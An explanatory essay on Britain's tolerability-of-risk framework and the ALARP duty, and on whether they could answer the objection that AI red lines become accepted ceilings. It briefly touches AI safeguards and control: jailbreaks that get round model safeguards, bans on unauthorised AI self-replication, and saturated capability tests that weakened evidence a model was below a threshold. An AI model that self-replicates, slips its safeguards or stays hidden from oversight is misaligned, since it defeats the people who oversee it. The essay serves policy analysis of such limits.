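# Tolerability of risk and ALARP as a model for layered AI red lines

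## Red lines, risk limits and where the British framework came from

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, uses the tolerability of risk framework to decide how much danger an employer or plant operator may impose on other people. HSE sorts risks into three regions (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable) and attaches different duties to each. Even when a risk is below the unacceptable region, the law requires those who create it to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE wrote the framework for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later applied it to every kind of work hazard.

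People who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence have mostly asked for something simpler than the British framework, a red line. This is an agreed limit that an AI system, its developer or its user must never cross, whatever the benefit. Critics reply that a limit meant to mark the worst tolerable conduct comes to be treated as good enough. This is the ceiling-as-floor objection. The central question is whether a British-style duty to keep reducing risk even when it is already below the line, enforced by a regulator, would answer that objection for AI.

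### Hazard, risk and who answers for them

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. A hazard is a thing's inherent potential for harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. A tank of petrol is a hazard even if nobody goes near it. The risk is the chance that it catches fire and burns the driver who fills his lorry there, which depends on the state of the valves, the driver's training and the number of deliveries.

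What counts as the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. In HSE's example of a stored flammable substance, HSE prefers to start from the storage rather than the substance's chemistry, because this leads directly to things a manager can do: keep none of it, keep less, switch to something safer, or store it better. HSE expects people to list only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, and whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake belongs on the list depends on how bad the consequences would be. The courts have read "risk" in section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act as the possibility of danger, so the duty applies before anyone is in actual danger.

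Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular kind of person. HSE usually calculates it for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives beside the plant fence all year. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Suppose a chlorine store fails on average once in 100,000 years and a failure would kill everyone within a kilometre. Each neighbour bears an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, whether the neighbours are one farming family or a town of 5,000. The societal risk is very different, because the town faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing 5,000 people at once. HSE also weighs "societal concerns", which include the loss of public confidence a disaster can bring. It has proposed numerical criteria for only a few categories of risk, such as individual deaths and accidents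 that kill many people.

The dutyholder is the person or company legally responsible for controlling a risk, such as the operator of an oil platform. The regulator is the public body that checks whether dutyholders comply and can act against those who do not. HSE regulates chemical works, for example, while the local council usually regulates restaurant kitchens. In the most dangerous industries, the dutyholder must also produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reactor operator, for instance, might use test results and failure calculations to argue that the core will stay cool if a main pipe breaks. The regulator's inspectors then look for weaknesses in the argument.

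### From one reactor to every workplace

Parliament created the legal duty well before anyone drew the three regions. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their employees, and members of the public whom their work may endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act also set up a Health and Safety Commission to propose laws and standards, and HSE to advise it and enforce the law. HSE also licensed nuclear power stations until that job passed to a separate Office for Nuclear Regulation. The Act did not set a numerical limit on the risk to workers or the public.

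That gap became a problem when the state electricity company wanted to build Britain's first pressurised-water reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations that it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and published a revised edition in 1992 after taking comments.

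Extending the scheme beyond nuclear power took longer. HSE put out a discussion document in May 1999, received more than 150 responses and published the final text, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in 2001. In the preface, HSE's leaders linked the need for the document to public alarm over mad cow disease, food and the railways, which had increased demands that regulators explain their decisions. By HSE's own account of the consultation, most respondents welcomed the wider use of the scheme, and none named a field in which the tolerability criteria would cause difficulty. The scheme did spread to other fields. In April 2019, for example, the energy company Vattenfall filed a copy of the 2001 text with the officials examining its plan for an offshore wind farm at Thanet.

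HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. A risk is tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that it is worth taking and that somebody is properly controlling it. Some of the people who bear the risk may still object to it. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and left advice to individual dutyholders to other publications. Many companies told HSE that they wanted to copy the method. HSE welcomed this, on condition that they recognise that a regulator applies the framework in a different context from theirs. The same caution would apply to an AI developer that sorted its own risks into three regions.

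### Lines around conduct and lines at a level of risk

Campaigners draw most AI red lines around conduct, and they distinguish the conduct of people from that of machines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference with two examples. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces restricts a use, so it applies to whoever deploys the system, even if the system is technically capable of surveillance. A red line on behaviour applies to the system's design. Developers must build the system so that it cannot carry out public surveillance, even for a user with a legitimate task that surveillance would help. This restriction must also withstand "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get round a model's safeguards.

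The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, list further examples of both sorts. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The behaviours include self-replication without explicit human authorisation. The list also includes a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

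A red line drawn at a level of risk fixes a likelihood and severity of harm that no activity may exceed, instead of listing forbidden acts. HSE's unacceptable region is a limit of this kind. For AI, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommended in its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* that governments set interim risk thresholds for advanced systems and commit to revising them. It conceded that AI safety is less mature than industries that base their thresholds on scientific and experimental evidence. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies made a looser promise to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The wording is close to HSE's, but the companies were to set the thresholds themselves.

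An inspector with access can check compliance with a ban on conduct, such as whether a defence ministry has handed launch authority to a model, without estimating a probability. But a ban covers only the conduct its drafters thought of. A risk limit also covers unforeseen cases, though it requires an estimate of the risk, and for harms that have never happened that estimate may be little better than a guess.

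The distinction also blurs in practice, because a ban on a behaviour raises the question of how sure the developer must be that the system will never engage in it. The OECD.AI post puts the burden of proof on developers, who would need a safety case before release, and compares them with nuclear operators, who must demonstrate extraordinarily low probabilities of failure before they start a plant. Even a ban therefore implies a maximum acceptable probability of violation, which somebody has to choose. According to the post, developers of many systems built on large language models probably cannot currently show that those systems will not cross the line.

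Some proposed red lines are matters of degree. In December 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that helps to run the Global Call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss what AI should never do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports support among participants for keeping a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or create emotional attachments, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. The participants did not specify how large a proportion. Self-improving AI raised a similar problem. Developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so there is no obvious point at which to forbid the process, and participants expected any limit to be contentious both technically and politically.

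The OECD.AI post proposes that regulators and experts reduce this kind of vagueness by marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. HSE's scheme also has a middle zone, but HSE does not try to eliminate it. A risk can stay there for decades, and the dutyholder has obligations throughout.

### The Global Call and the end of 2026

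The organisers launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines were operational and robustly enforced. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch. By mid-2026 there were more than 300 signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

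In their notes on next steps, the organisers set an easier target for the same date. They would accept either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing states opened talks on a binding treaty. By the start of December 2026 governments had produced neither, although they had signed many other documents.

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the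 statement is not binding and does not specify those thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. At the Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI outright, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation.

The next text was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories were nine governments, including Britain's, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. The developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and all parties agreed to share information about serious incidents. These commitments concern process, and the declaration contains no prohibitions or agreed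 level of risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the absence of shared risk limits and reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which manages the Global Call with The Future Society, thinks the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The General Assembly will also consider a resolution on AI governance in December, but it differs from the one the campaigners had in mind. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The sponsors want developing countries to have wider access to AI and do not want a few companies and states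 to monopolise it. Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. The draft excludes military uses, so it does not cover two of the campaign's own examples, nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons.

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states keep to that timetable, they will have a framework near the end of 2027, a year after the campaign's deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants to ensure humanity retains control over the technology.

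## The objection that a line makes everything below it look acceptable

This objection combines three claims that need different evidence. If a motorway has a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, the legal claim is that driving at 70 is allowed because the law forbids only higher speeds. The behavioural claim is that drivers go at 70 when they would have been happy at 60. The moral claim is that people come to regard 70 as a decent speed, even in fog, because the authorities have only ever condemned driving faster than that. Each claim can be true without the others. Drivers in a country with no other traffic law might stay at 60 out of caution, and 70 might become the usual speed in a country where everyone still disapproves of it.

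### What is not forbidden is allowed

The legal claim depends on two premises. The first is that whatever the law doesn't prohibit is permitted, which is generally true for private people and companies. The second is that no other rule covers the conduct the ban leaves out, which is often false. A British driver doing 50 mph in thick fog may be within the speed limit and still be guilty of careless driving. To refute the claim for a particular AI ban, a lawyer only has to find another binding duty that covers the same developer and the same conduct.

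In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences he can predict. On this view, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make a man suffer if he does or omits certain things. Where no court will act, the bad man has no legal duty, whatever his neighbours think of him.

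Holmes also applied this to conduct on the forbidden side of a line. The bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size on the same act. Holmes noted that someone who takes property under a statute that permits it pays its fair value, and so does someone who takes it wrongfully and cannot give it back. If a red line were backed only by a modest fine, a rich AI developer would likewise treat the fine as the price of crossing it.

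Holmes's bad man is not evidence for the behavioural claim, because Holmes did not try to establish how many people actually live that way. He asked his hearers to imagine themselves indifferent to morality only so that they could learn the rules accurately. He warned them not to take his words for cynicism, and he called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life".

Some designs for AI regulation fit the legal claim better than others. A proposal in Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, would start AI regulation with a "negative list" of explicit prohibitions. If legislators stopped at the list, everything not on it would be lawful unless an older, general law applied.

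Lawyers who study war have argued over how much such silence permits. After President Obama's final address on war and peace, a contributor to the legal forum Just Security argued that the laws of war limit deadly force but do not authorise force that other laws forbid. Human rights law also applies, so an air strike can satisfy the laws of war and still be unlawful. Similarly, a treaty that banned AI systems from copying themselves without permission would not make it lawful for a system to break into someone's server without copying itself there, because ordinary laws against computer intrusion would still apply.

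### Moving up to the line

The behavioural claim holds only if people know where the line is, gain something by getting closer to it, face no other disadvantage for doing so, and would have stayed further back without the line. If a company was always going to build an agent that can obtain passwords and rent servers, a ban on self-replication did not cause that choice, even if the agent comes close to what the ban prohibits.

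Researchers can test the claim by comparing conduct before and after a limit is imposed, or by comparing similar firms with and without one. If careful firms maintain their standards, or keep improving without being required to, the claim is false. Workplace exposure limits, which cap how much of a chemical workers may breathe, allow this kind of test. A limit might also let careful firms slacken while forcing careless ones to improve, in which case total harm could still fall.

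The Harvard law professor Duncan Kennedy set out the reasoning behind the claim in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), which contrasts rules with standards. A rule tells an official to respond in a fixed way to facts that are easy to establish, such as allowing people to make binding contracts at 21. A standard, such as good faith or reasonable care, refers directly to what the law is trying to achieve, and a judge has to apply it case by case. The British duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable is a standard in this sense. Rules are more predictable and leave officials less room for bias, but they never fit their purpose exactly, since some people of 20 have mature judgement and some people of 30 do not.

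The bad man exploits the cases that a rule misses. If he knows exactly where the law of fraud stops, he can "walk the line", cheating people without breaking the rule. Under a general standard of honesty he cannot be sure how close is too close, so he may disclose more than he has to.

Kennedy gave three replies in favour of rules. First, a vague standard frightens people away from useful conduct. Second, it may deter less than a clear rule, because people discount a punishment that might never come, while a mild but almost certain penalty can keep them in check. Third, a clear rule warns potential victims to protect themselves, as when a buyer inspects the goods because he knows that the courts will not help him.

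The last of these replies is weak for AI because the people a dangerous model might harm cannot inspect it. The point about certainty is stronger. A regulator that has to prove that a company breached a vague standard may rarely win when the company has better engineers and more lawyers, and the company will learn this quickly.

Kennedy was collecting the arguments that lawyers usually make on each side, and he offered no data on how often people walk the line. His example also differs from the AI case, because a fraudster wants something very close to what the law forbids. A developer probably doesn't want its system to copy itself across the internet, but it may want an agent with most of the skills that copying requires, because customers will pay for one that can administer servers.

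Campaigners want AI red lines to be rules in Kennedy's sense, which makes the lines open to this problem. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight others, calls for prohibited behaviours to be well defined and measurable. Developers can then tell exactly which behaviours a ban leaves out.

### Respectability for whatever the ban leaves out

The moral claim assumes that people take a thing's legality as a sign that it is acceptable, that they would judge it more harshly if there were no ban on something worse, and that the harsher judgement would be right. Researchers could test the first two assumptions by describing an unpleasant but lawful use of AI to two groups of people, telling only one group that a treaty bans a worse use, and comparing the verdicts. If the informed group were no more lenient, that would be evidence against the claim. If the ban made people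 more suspicious of similar conduct, the claim would fail. No survey could settle the third assumption, because it is a moral judgement.

The best-known case for the claim comes from the laws of war. During the 43-day Gulf War of 1991, leaders of the US-led coalition repeatedly invoked international law to condemn Iraqi conduct and praise their own restraint, and the war gained a reputation as one of the cleanest and most legal in history. In *The Legitimation of Violence*, af Jochnick and Normand (1994) argued that this reputation depended on the unstated assumption that a legal war is more humane than an illegal one. They pointed out that a legal war is only one that complies with a set of technical guidelines. By their account, most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000.

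In "The Legitimation of Violence", Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand went further than the objection requires. They argued that states deliberately wrote the laws of war to favour military necessity over humanitarian values, which is why the laws left so much violence alone. "Through law, violence has been legitimated," they wrote. They did not conclude that people should give up on such laws, and they thought states might yet agree on effective ones. If the argument carries over to AI, the red lines to distrust are those that developers accept most readily, since these may forbid only what nobody was planning to do.

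Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in the Royal Air Force, examined the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023). He distinguished between an act being socially accepted and it meeting legal and ethical standards. The law alone cannot ensure that an act meets both standards. A commander may lawfully attack a military target in the hope of killing the civilians beside it, provided that he takes the required precautions and the expected harm to them is not excessive. Under just war theories he acts wrongly, because they require good intention. But Tinkler thought that the law can win social acceptance for such an act, and noted that NATO in Kosovo and the American military in Iraq four years later both publicized their compliance with the law.

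This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Governments cite the law because they believe it persuades people, and they may be mistaken. Tinkler acknowledged that there is little scientific data on how far compliance shapes opinion. He also rejected the idea that states forbid only what their armies have no use for. The ban on indiscriminate attacks in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions went far beyond the practice of the time, and it now binds all states as custom. Scholars still disagree about the wider claim. Piperides (2025) sides with the critics in *How International Legal Humanitarianism Legitimises War and the Deprivation of Human Life*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow.

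Tinkler thinks that people who insist on the humanitarian purpose of the laws of war make the public more willing to accept conduct that they themselves deplore. Similarly, a campaigner who promises that red lines will make AI safe gives developers more cover for conduct that the lines allow than one who says that the lines forbid a few catastrophes.

### Who says this about AI

Very few people have stated the objection in print about AI bans. It mostly extends these older arguments about fraud and war. The moral claim appears to have no published advocate in the AI debate.

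The closest thing to the behavioural claim is a passage in a Substack post, *The problem with defining an AGI*, about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The post argues that courts manage with fuzzy definitions in ordinary criminal law partly because the threat of prison gives people a strong incentive "not to dance around the line", whereas a ban on AGI would probably begin as product safety law. It recommends banning the precursors that make an extinction-capable system plausible, instead of banning the possibility of extinction itself. Companies could still walk up to the line, but they would be further from disaster when they got there.

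Supporters of bans have supplied one premise of the moral claim, that a ban sends a message. The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* recommends banning emotion detection, social scoring and the use of surveillance data to set wages, among other things, because such rules "send a clear message" that the public decides how AI is used. If so, leaving a use off the list may send a message too, and an employer could present a use of surveillance data that the list omits as approved. AI Now describes the list as growing, which makes that reading harder to defend, though it may not stop anyone from adopting it.

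*Resilience requires clear limits*, an essay published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, makes the opposite prediction. It warns that without clear limits, societies risk normalising practices that undermine equality before the law, freedom of expression and personal autonomy. Both predictions could be right, because they use different baselines. Critics compare a red line with a fuller system of regulation and find that the line permits too much. The essay compares clear limits with having none, in which case companies can already do as they like. Neither side has produced data on what people come to regard as normal.

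### Lines that move and lines that drift

Two other complaints about red lines often come up in the same discussions. One is that developers and governments redraw a line once an AI system reaches it. The other is that a line precise enough to enforce no longer tracks the danger that led people to draw it.

A line can move without a formal decision. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer show that the model was below the company's threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Five initially gave answers suggesting that the model could replace a junior researcher, or soon would. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that they had misread the question or changed their minds. The written threshold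 stayed the same, but the evidence that the model was below it became much weaker.

The second complaint is prominent in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). They invited 182 researchers to interviews and 25 agreed, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were about AI systems that do AI research, which might speed up their own improvement. Twenty of the 25 counted this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

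The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed, which is closer to an alarm than to a prohibition. Participants disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea. Field and colleagues call them split in the abstract and sceptical in the conclusion. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reporting, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds. The participants' reasons are more useful than the proportions, because we can't infer much about the field as a whole from a small, non-random sample whose answers were sorted into categories that only one person developed.

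A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Self-improvement is the real worry, but nobody can measure it directly. A regulator could use a coding test score instead, but a model might score high without being able to improve itself, or score low and still be dangerous. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that early lines would block useful work and late ones would be useless. One employee of an AI company expected that the industry might reach any near-term threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". If many people react that way, it would help explain why lines move.

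The ceiling-as-floor objection differs from all the criticisms in the interviews because it would remain even if the defects they describe were repaired. If nobody could ever move a line, the first complaint would disappear, and if a test measured the danger perfectly, so would the second. A company could still work right up to that line and describe itself as responsible. Drift does make this easier, because a company can stay under the threshold score while the underlying risk rises.

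The interviews also suggest that such conduct would be hard to see. Field and colleagues say in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Their results section gives a lower figure, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer. If the researchers who expect this are right, people outside a company may not know how close to a line it is working.

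### Red lines as a minimum

Proponents reply that nobody intended red lines to be the only safeguard. The World Economic Forum article says its examples are "not intended to be exhaustive" and calls red lines a starting point, to be combined with certification, safety cases and continuous monitoring. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes the Global Call's proposals as narrow prohibitions on the most severe risks. At its December 2025 meeting, The Future Society held separate closed sessions on red lines and on the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* favours a list short enough to memorise, to set a "moral floor", and accepts that ten sentences cannot replace regulation.

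*Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, clarifies the reply by separating harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard can fix. The organisation reserves red lines for inherent harms and wants them to be the "minimum common denominator for accountability", which leaves the reducible harms to other rules. It notes that human rights law already obliges companies to respect privacy and equality, but its recommendations to governments and companies all concern the red lines.

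Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, add that the wider regulatory system needs prohibitions to work. An AI impact assessment has real consequences only if it can end in a decision not to proceed. They describe existing frameworks as imposing duties throughout an AI system's life and, in some cases, banning systems.

This answers the legal claim wherever those other duties exist and bind the developer, but mostly they do not. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no leading AI developer. Sixteen had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction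 legally required model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. The paper is a working draft and excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. California, for one, has passed a law placing duties on the largest developers.

Proponents have offered less against the behavioural and moral claims. They can truthfully say that they mean a red line as a minimum, but companies and the public will decide how to treat it. More duties of the kind Schwab and colleagues looked for would not be enough either. A developer could assess its risks, submit to evaluation and report every serious incident while its systems stayed just short of the line, because none of those duties requires it to reduce the risk, as the British duty would.

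## The three regions and the numbers that separate them

The British duty to reduce risk applies at every level of risk, but how much it requires depends on the size of the risk. HSE shows this with an inverted triangle. An activity sits higher in the triangle the more it endangers individuals and the more societal concern it causes. The unacceptable region is at the wide top, the broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, and the tolerable region is between them.

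HSE still uses the 2001 framework. In June 2025 it was moving the text to web pages with "no intent to change the principles", though it was also reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors. The nuclear regulator, ONR, says the tolerability of risk is "at the heart of our framework".

### What each region allows

HSE rules out, as a matter of principle, any activity whose risk falls in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits. Operators normally respond by changing the activity until its risk falls in one of the other regions. A chemical company might store less chlorine, for example, or move the tank away from houses. If no change is enough, the company has to stop the activity unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

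In the tolerable region the activity can go ahead because people want what it provides, such as jobs, cheaper goods, or electricity and water. In return, HSE expects the dutyholder to assess the risk using the best available scientific evidence, or the best scientific advice where there is no evidence, and to base its controls on that assessment. The dutyholder must also keep the remaining risk ALARP, which means taking any further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. It must review the risk from time to time, since a precaution that was impracticable when a plant opened may be cheap ten years later.

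Risks in the broadly acceptable region are insignificant and adequately controlled, much like the risks people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for further action here, but the legal duty still applies, so employers should make any reasonably practicable improvement they find. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn HSE document for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed that companies following good practice in this region had no more to do, though HSE still wanted them to consider any obvious and cheap measures.

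Good practice is the minimum in every region, whatever the risk estimate. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a minute. A company therefore can't skip a standard precaution by showing that few people are exposed for long. Overall, HSE aims to reduce every risk until it is broadly acceptable or near the bottom of the tolerable region.

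### Why "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable"

The revised edition of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the clearest account of the difference between accepting and tolerating a risk. We accept a risk when we are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further if and when we can, so calling a risk tolerable implies that somebody still has work to do on it.

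HSE applied this to cancer-causing materials and poisons such as lead. It set a just tolerable level of exposure that no employer could exceed. The law also required employers to follow the best industrial practice, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable", although this requirement doesn't show that employers actually did better than the limit.

Under the rules in force in 2001, HSE normally set a maximum exposure limit for a chemical when it had serious effects and scientists could identify no safe level of exposure. HSE chose the level that employers could reasonably achieve in the kind of work where control was hardest. Most employers could therefore do better than the limit, and the regulations required them to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. HSE regarded these limits as the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions,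 even though they were concentrations in air and not probabilities of death.

HSE also held that experts alone should not decide what is tolerable. It said that the people who bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice about it, and that Parliament and the public must weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

### The limits for one person

For workers, HSE puts the upper boundary of the tolerable region at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. It chose this number in the nuclear document by looking at the risks British workers already ran. A risk of around 1 in 1,000 was the most any large group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. Over 40 years, this risk adds up to about a 4 per cent chance of death.

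The limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE thought this should clearly be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, and noted that the result was about the same as the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident. Its broader reason was that people demand much more protection from risks others impose on them than from risks they choose.

The boundary between the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. This is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which does not lead people to change how they live. In 2001 HSE compared it with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. HSE also pointed out that an activity with a risk this small can prevent more deaths than it causes, as electricity does by heating homes and running life-support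 machines.

Michael Barnes, who ran the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk to the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all large industrial plants but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because their designers could broadly achieve it. HSE can therefore demand more of new plants as technology improves without closing every old plant that falls short. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because a company could lower the average by counting more staff who never go near the reactor.

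HSE advises against most new housing near a major chemical site if a resident's yearly risk of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse would be above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds if it would be below 1 in a million. It examines the cases in between more closely. A dangerous dose could kill vulnerable people and would injure or severely distress most others. For developments with many highly susceptible people, the nuclear document gave a lower bound of 1 in 3 million. HSE can be stricter about new housing because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than altering a working plant.

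A low average risk can hide a higher risk to some people. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the lower boundary. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk than the average. HSE took firm enforcement action where appropriate and publicised the need for annual checks. It said that societal concerns "override averaged numerical considerations".

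### The limit for accidents that kill many people

HSE proposes a separate criterion for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A plant can fail this test while meeting the limits for individuals. Suppose a chemical works leaks gas once in 2,000 years on average, and each leak kills 50 of the 5,000 people who live nearby, depending on the wind. Each resident's risk of death is 1 in 200,000 a year, 20 times lower than the limit for the public, but the works exceeds the limit for societal risk.

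The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a factory site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The criterion comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE investigated whether the industrial installations could cause a major accident affecting the surrounding population. The investigation led to safety improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided the remaining risk was just tolerable. An official committee on dangerous substances then used Canvey as a reference point for judging the risks of transporting hazardous goods elsewhere. The limit is therefore based on what ministers were willing to accept in one place, and HSE generalised from it.

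HSE has not described the Canvey risk consistently. In the nuclear document it gave 1 in 5,000 a year as the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties, but an appendix gave the same frequency for 500 deaths. In 2001 HSE used that frequency for 50 deaths. Risk analysts often assume that if one accident would kill ten times as many people as another, it must be ten times less likely for the two to be equally tolerable. On that assumption, the 2001 criterion would allow an accident killing 500 people only once in 50,000 years, which makes it ten times stricter than the appendix. HSE does not explain the change in the paragraph where it traces its criterion to Canvey.

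HSE has used other figures for large accidents. In the nuclear document, it suggested that 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice. It noted that the Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below that level. HSE also proposed that the refuge protecting an offshore platform's crew from fire or explosion should have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of being breached. The 1988 edition of the nuclear document treated one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors as just tolerable. The revised edition instead favoured a limit for each plant, because governments would approve stations one at a time and nobody knew the risks of future designs.

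### How firm the numbers are

HSE says its criteria for deaths are "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", not rigid benchmarks for every circumstance. An explicit boundary is often unnecessary because regulations, official guidance and good practice already settle what a dutyholder must do. HSE adds that the upper limits "rarely bite".

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that the criteria are not set in law. But they report from their work as safety consultants that chemical sites using their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's, so in practice a guideline can constrain a company almost as a rule would.

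Companies also misapply the numbers. Stanley and colleagues found engineers who believed that if a given risk is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be ten times lower. That confuses individual with societal risk. Others apply the individual limit to a single accident, although individual risk covers every hazard a person faces. These mistakes can leave a plant without enough protection, or lead a company to pay for safety systems it does not need.

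HSE gives only one criterion for large accidents, with no figures for 10 deaths or 1,000. In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE used the ten-for-one assumption to extend the criterion to smaller and larger accidents, and put the lower line a hundred times below the upper one. It called risks above the upper line "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. HSE's policy then was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, but to ask companies to make reasonably cheap improvements voluntarily. For accidents that kill many people, HSE therefore applied the top region of the triangle less strictly than the model implies.

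### Rights at the top, costs below

HSE describes the triangle as combining three tests that regulators sometimes use on their own. An equity test starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets a maximum risk that nobody may be made to bear. A utility test compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. A technology test requires the most advanced controls available, whatever the circumstances.

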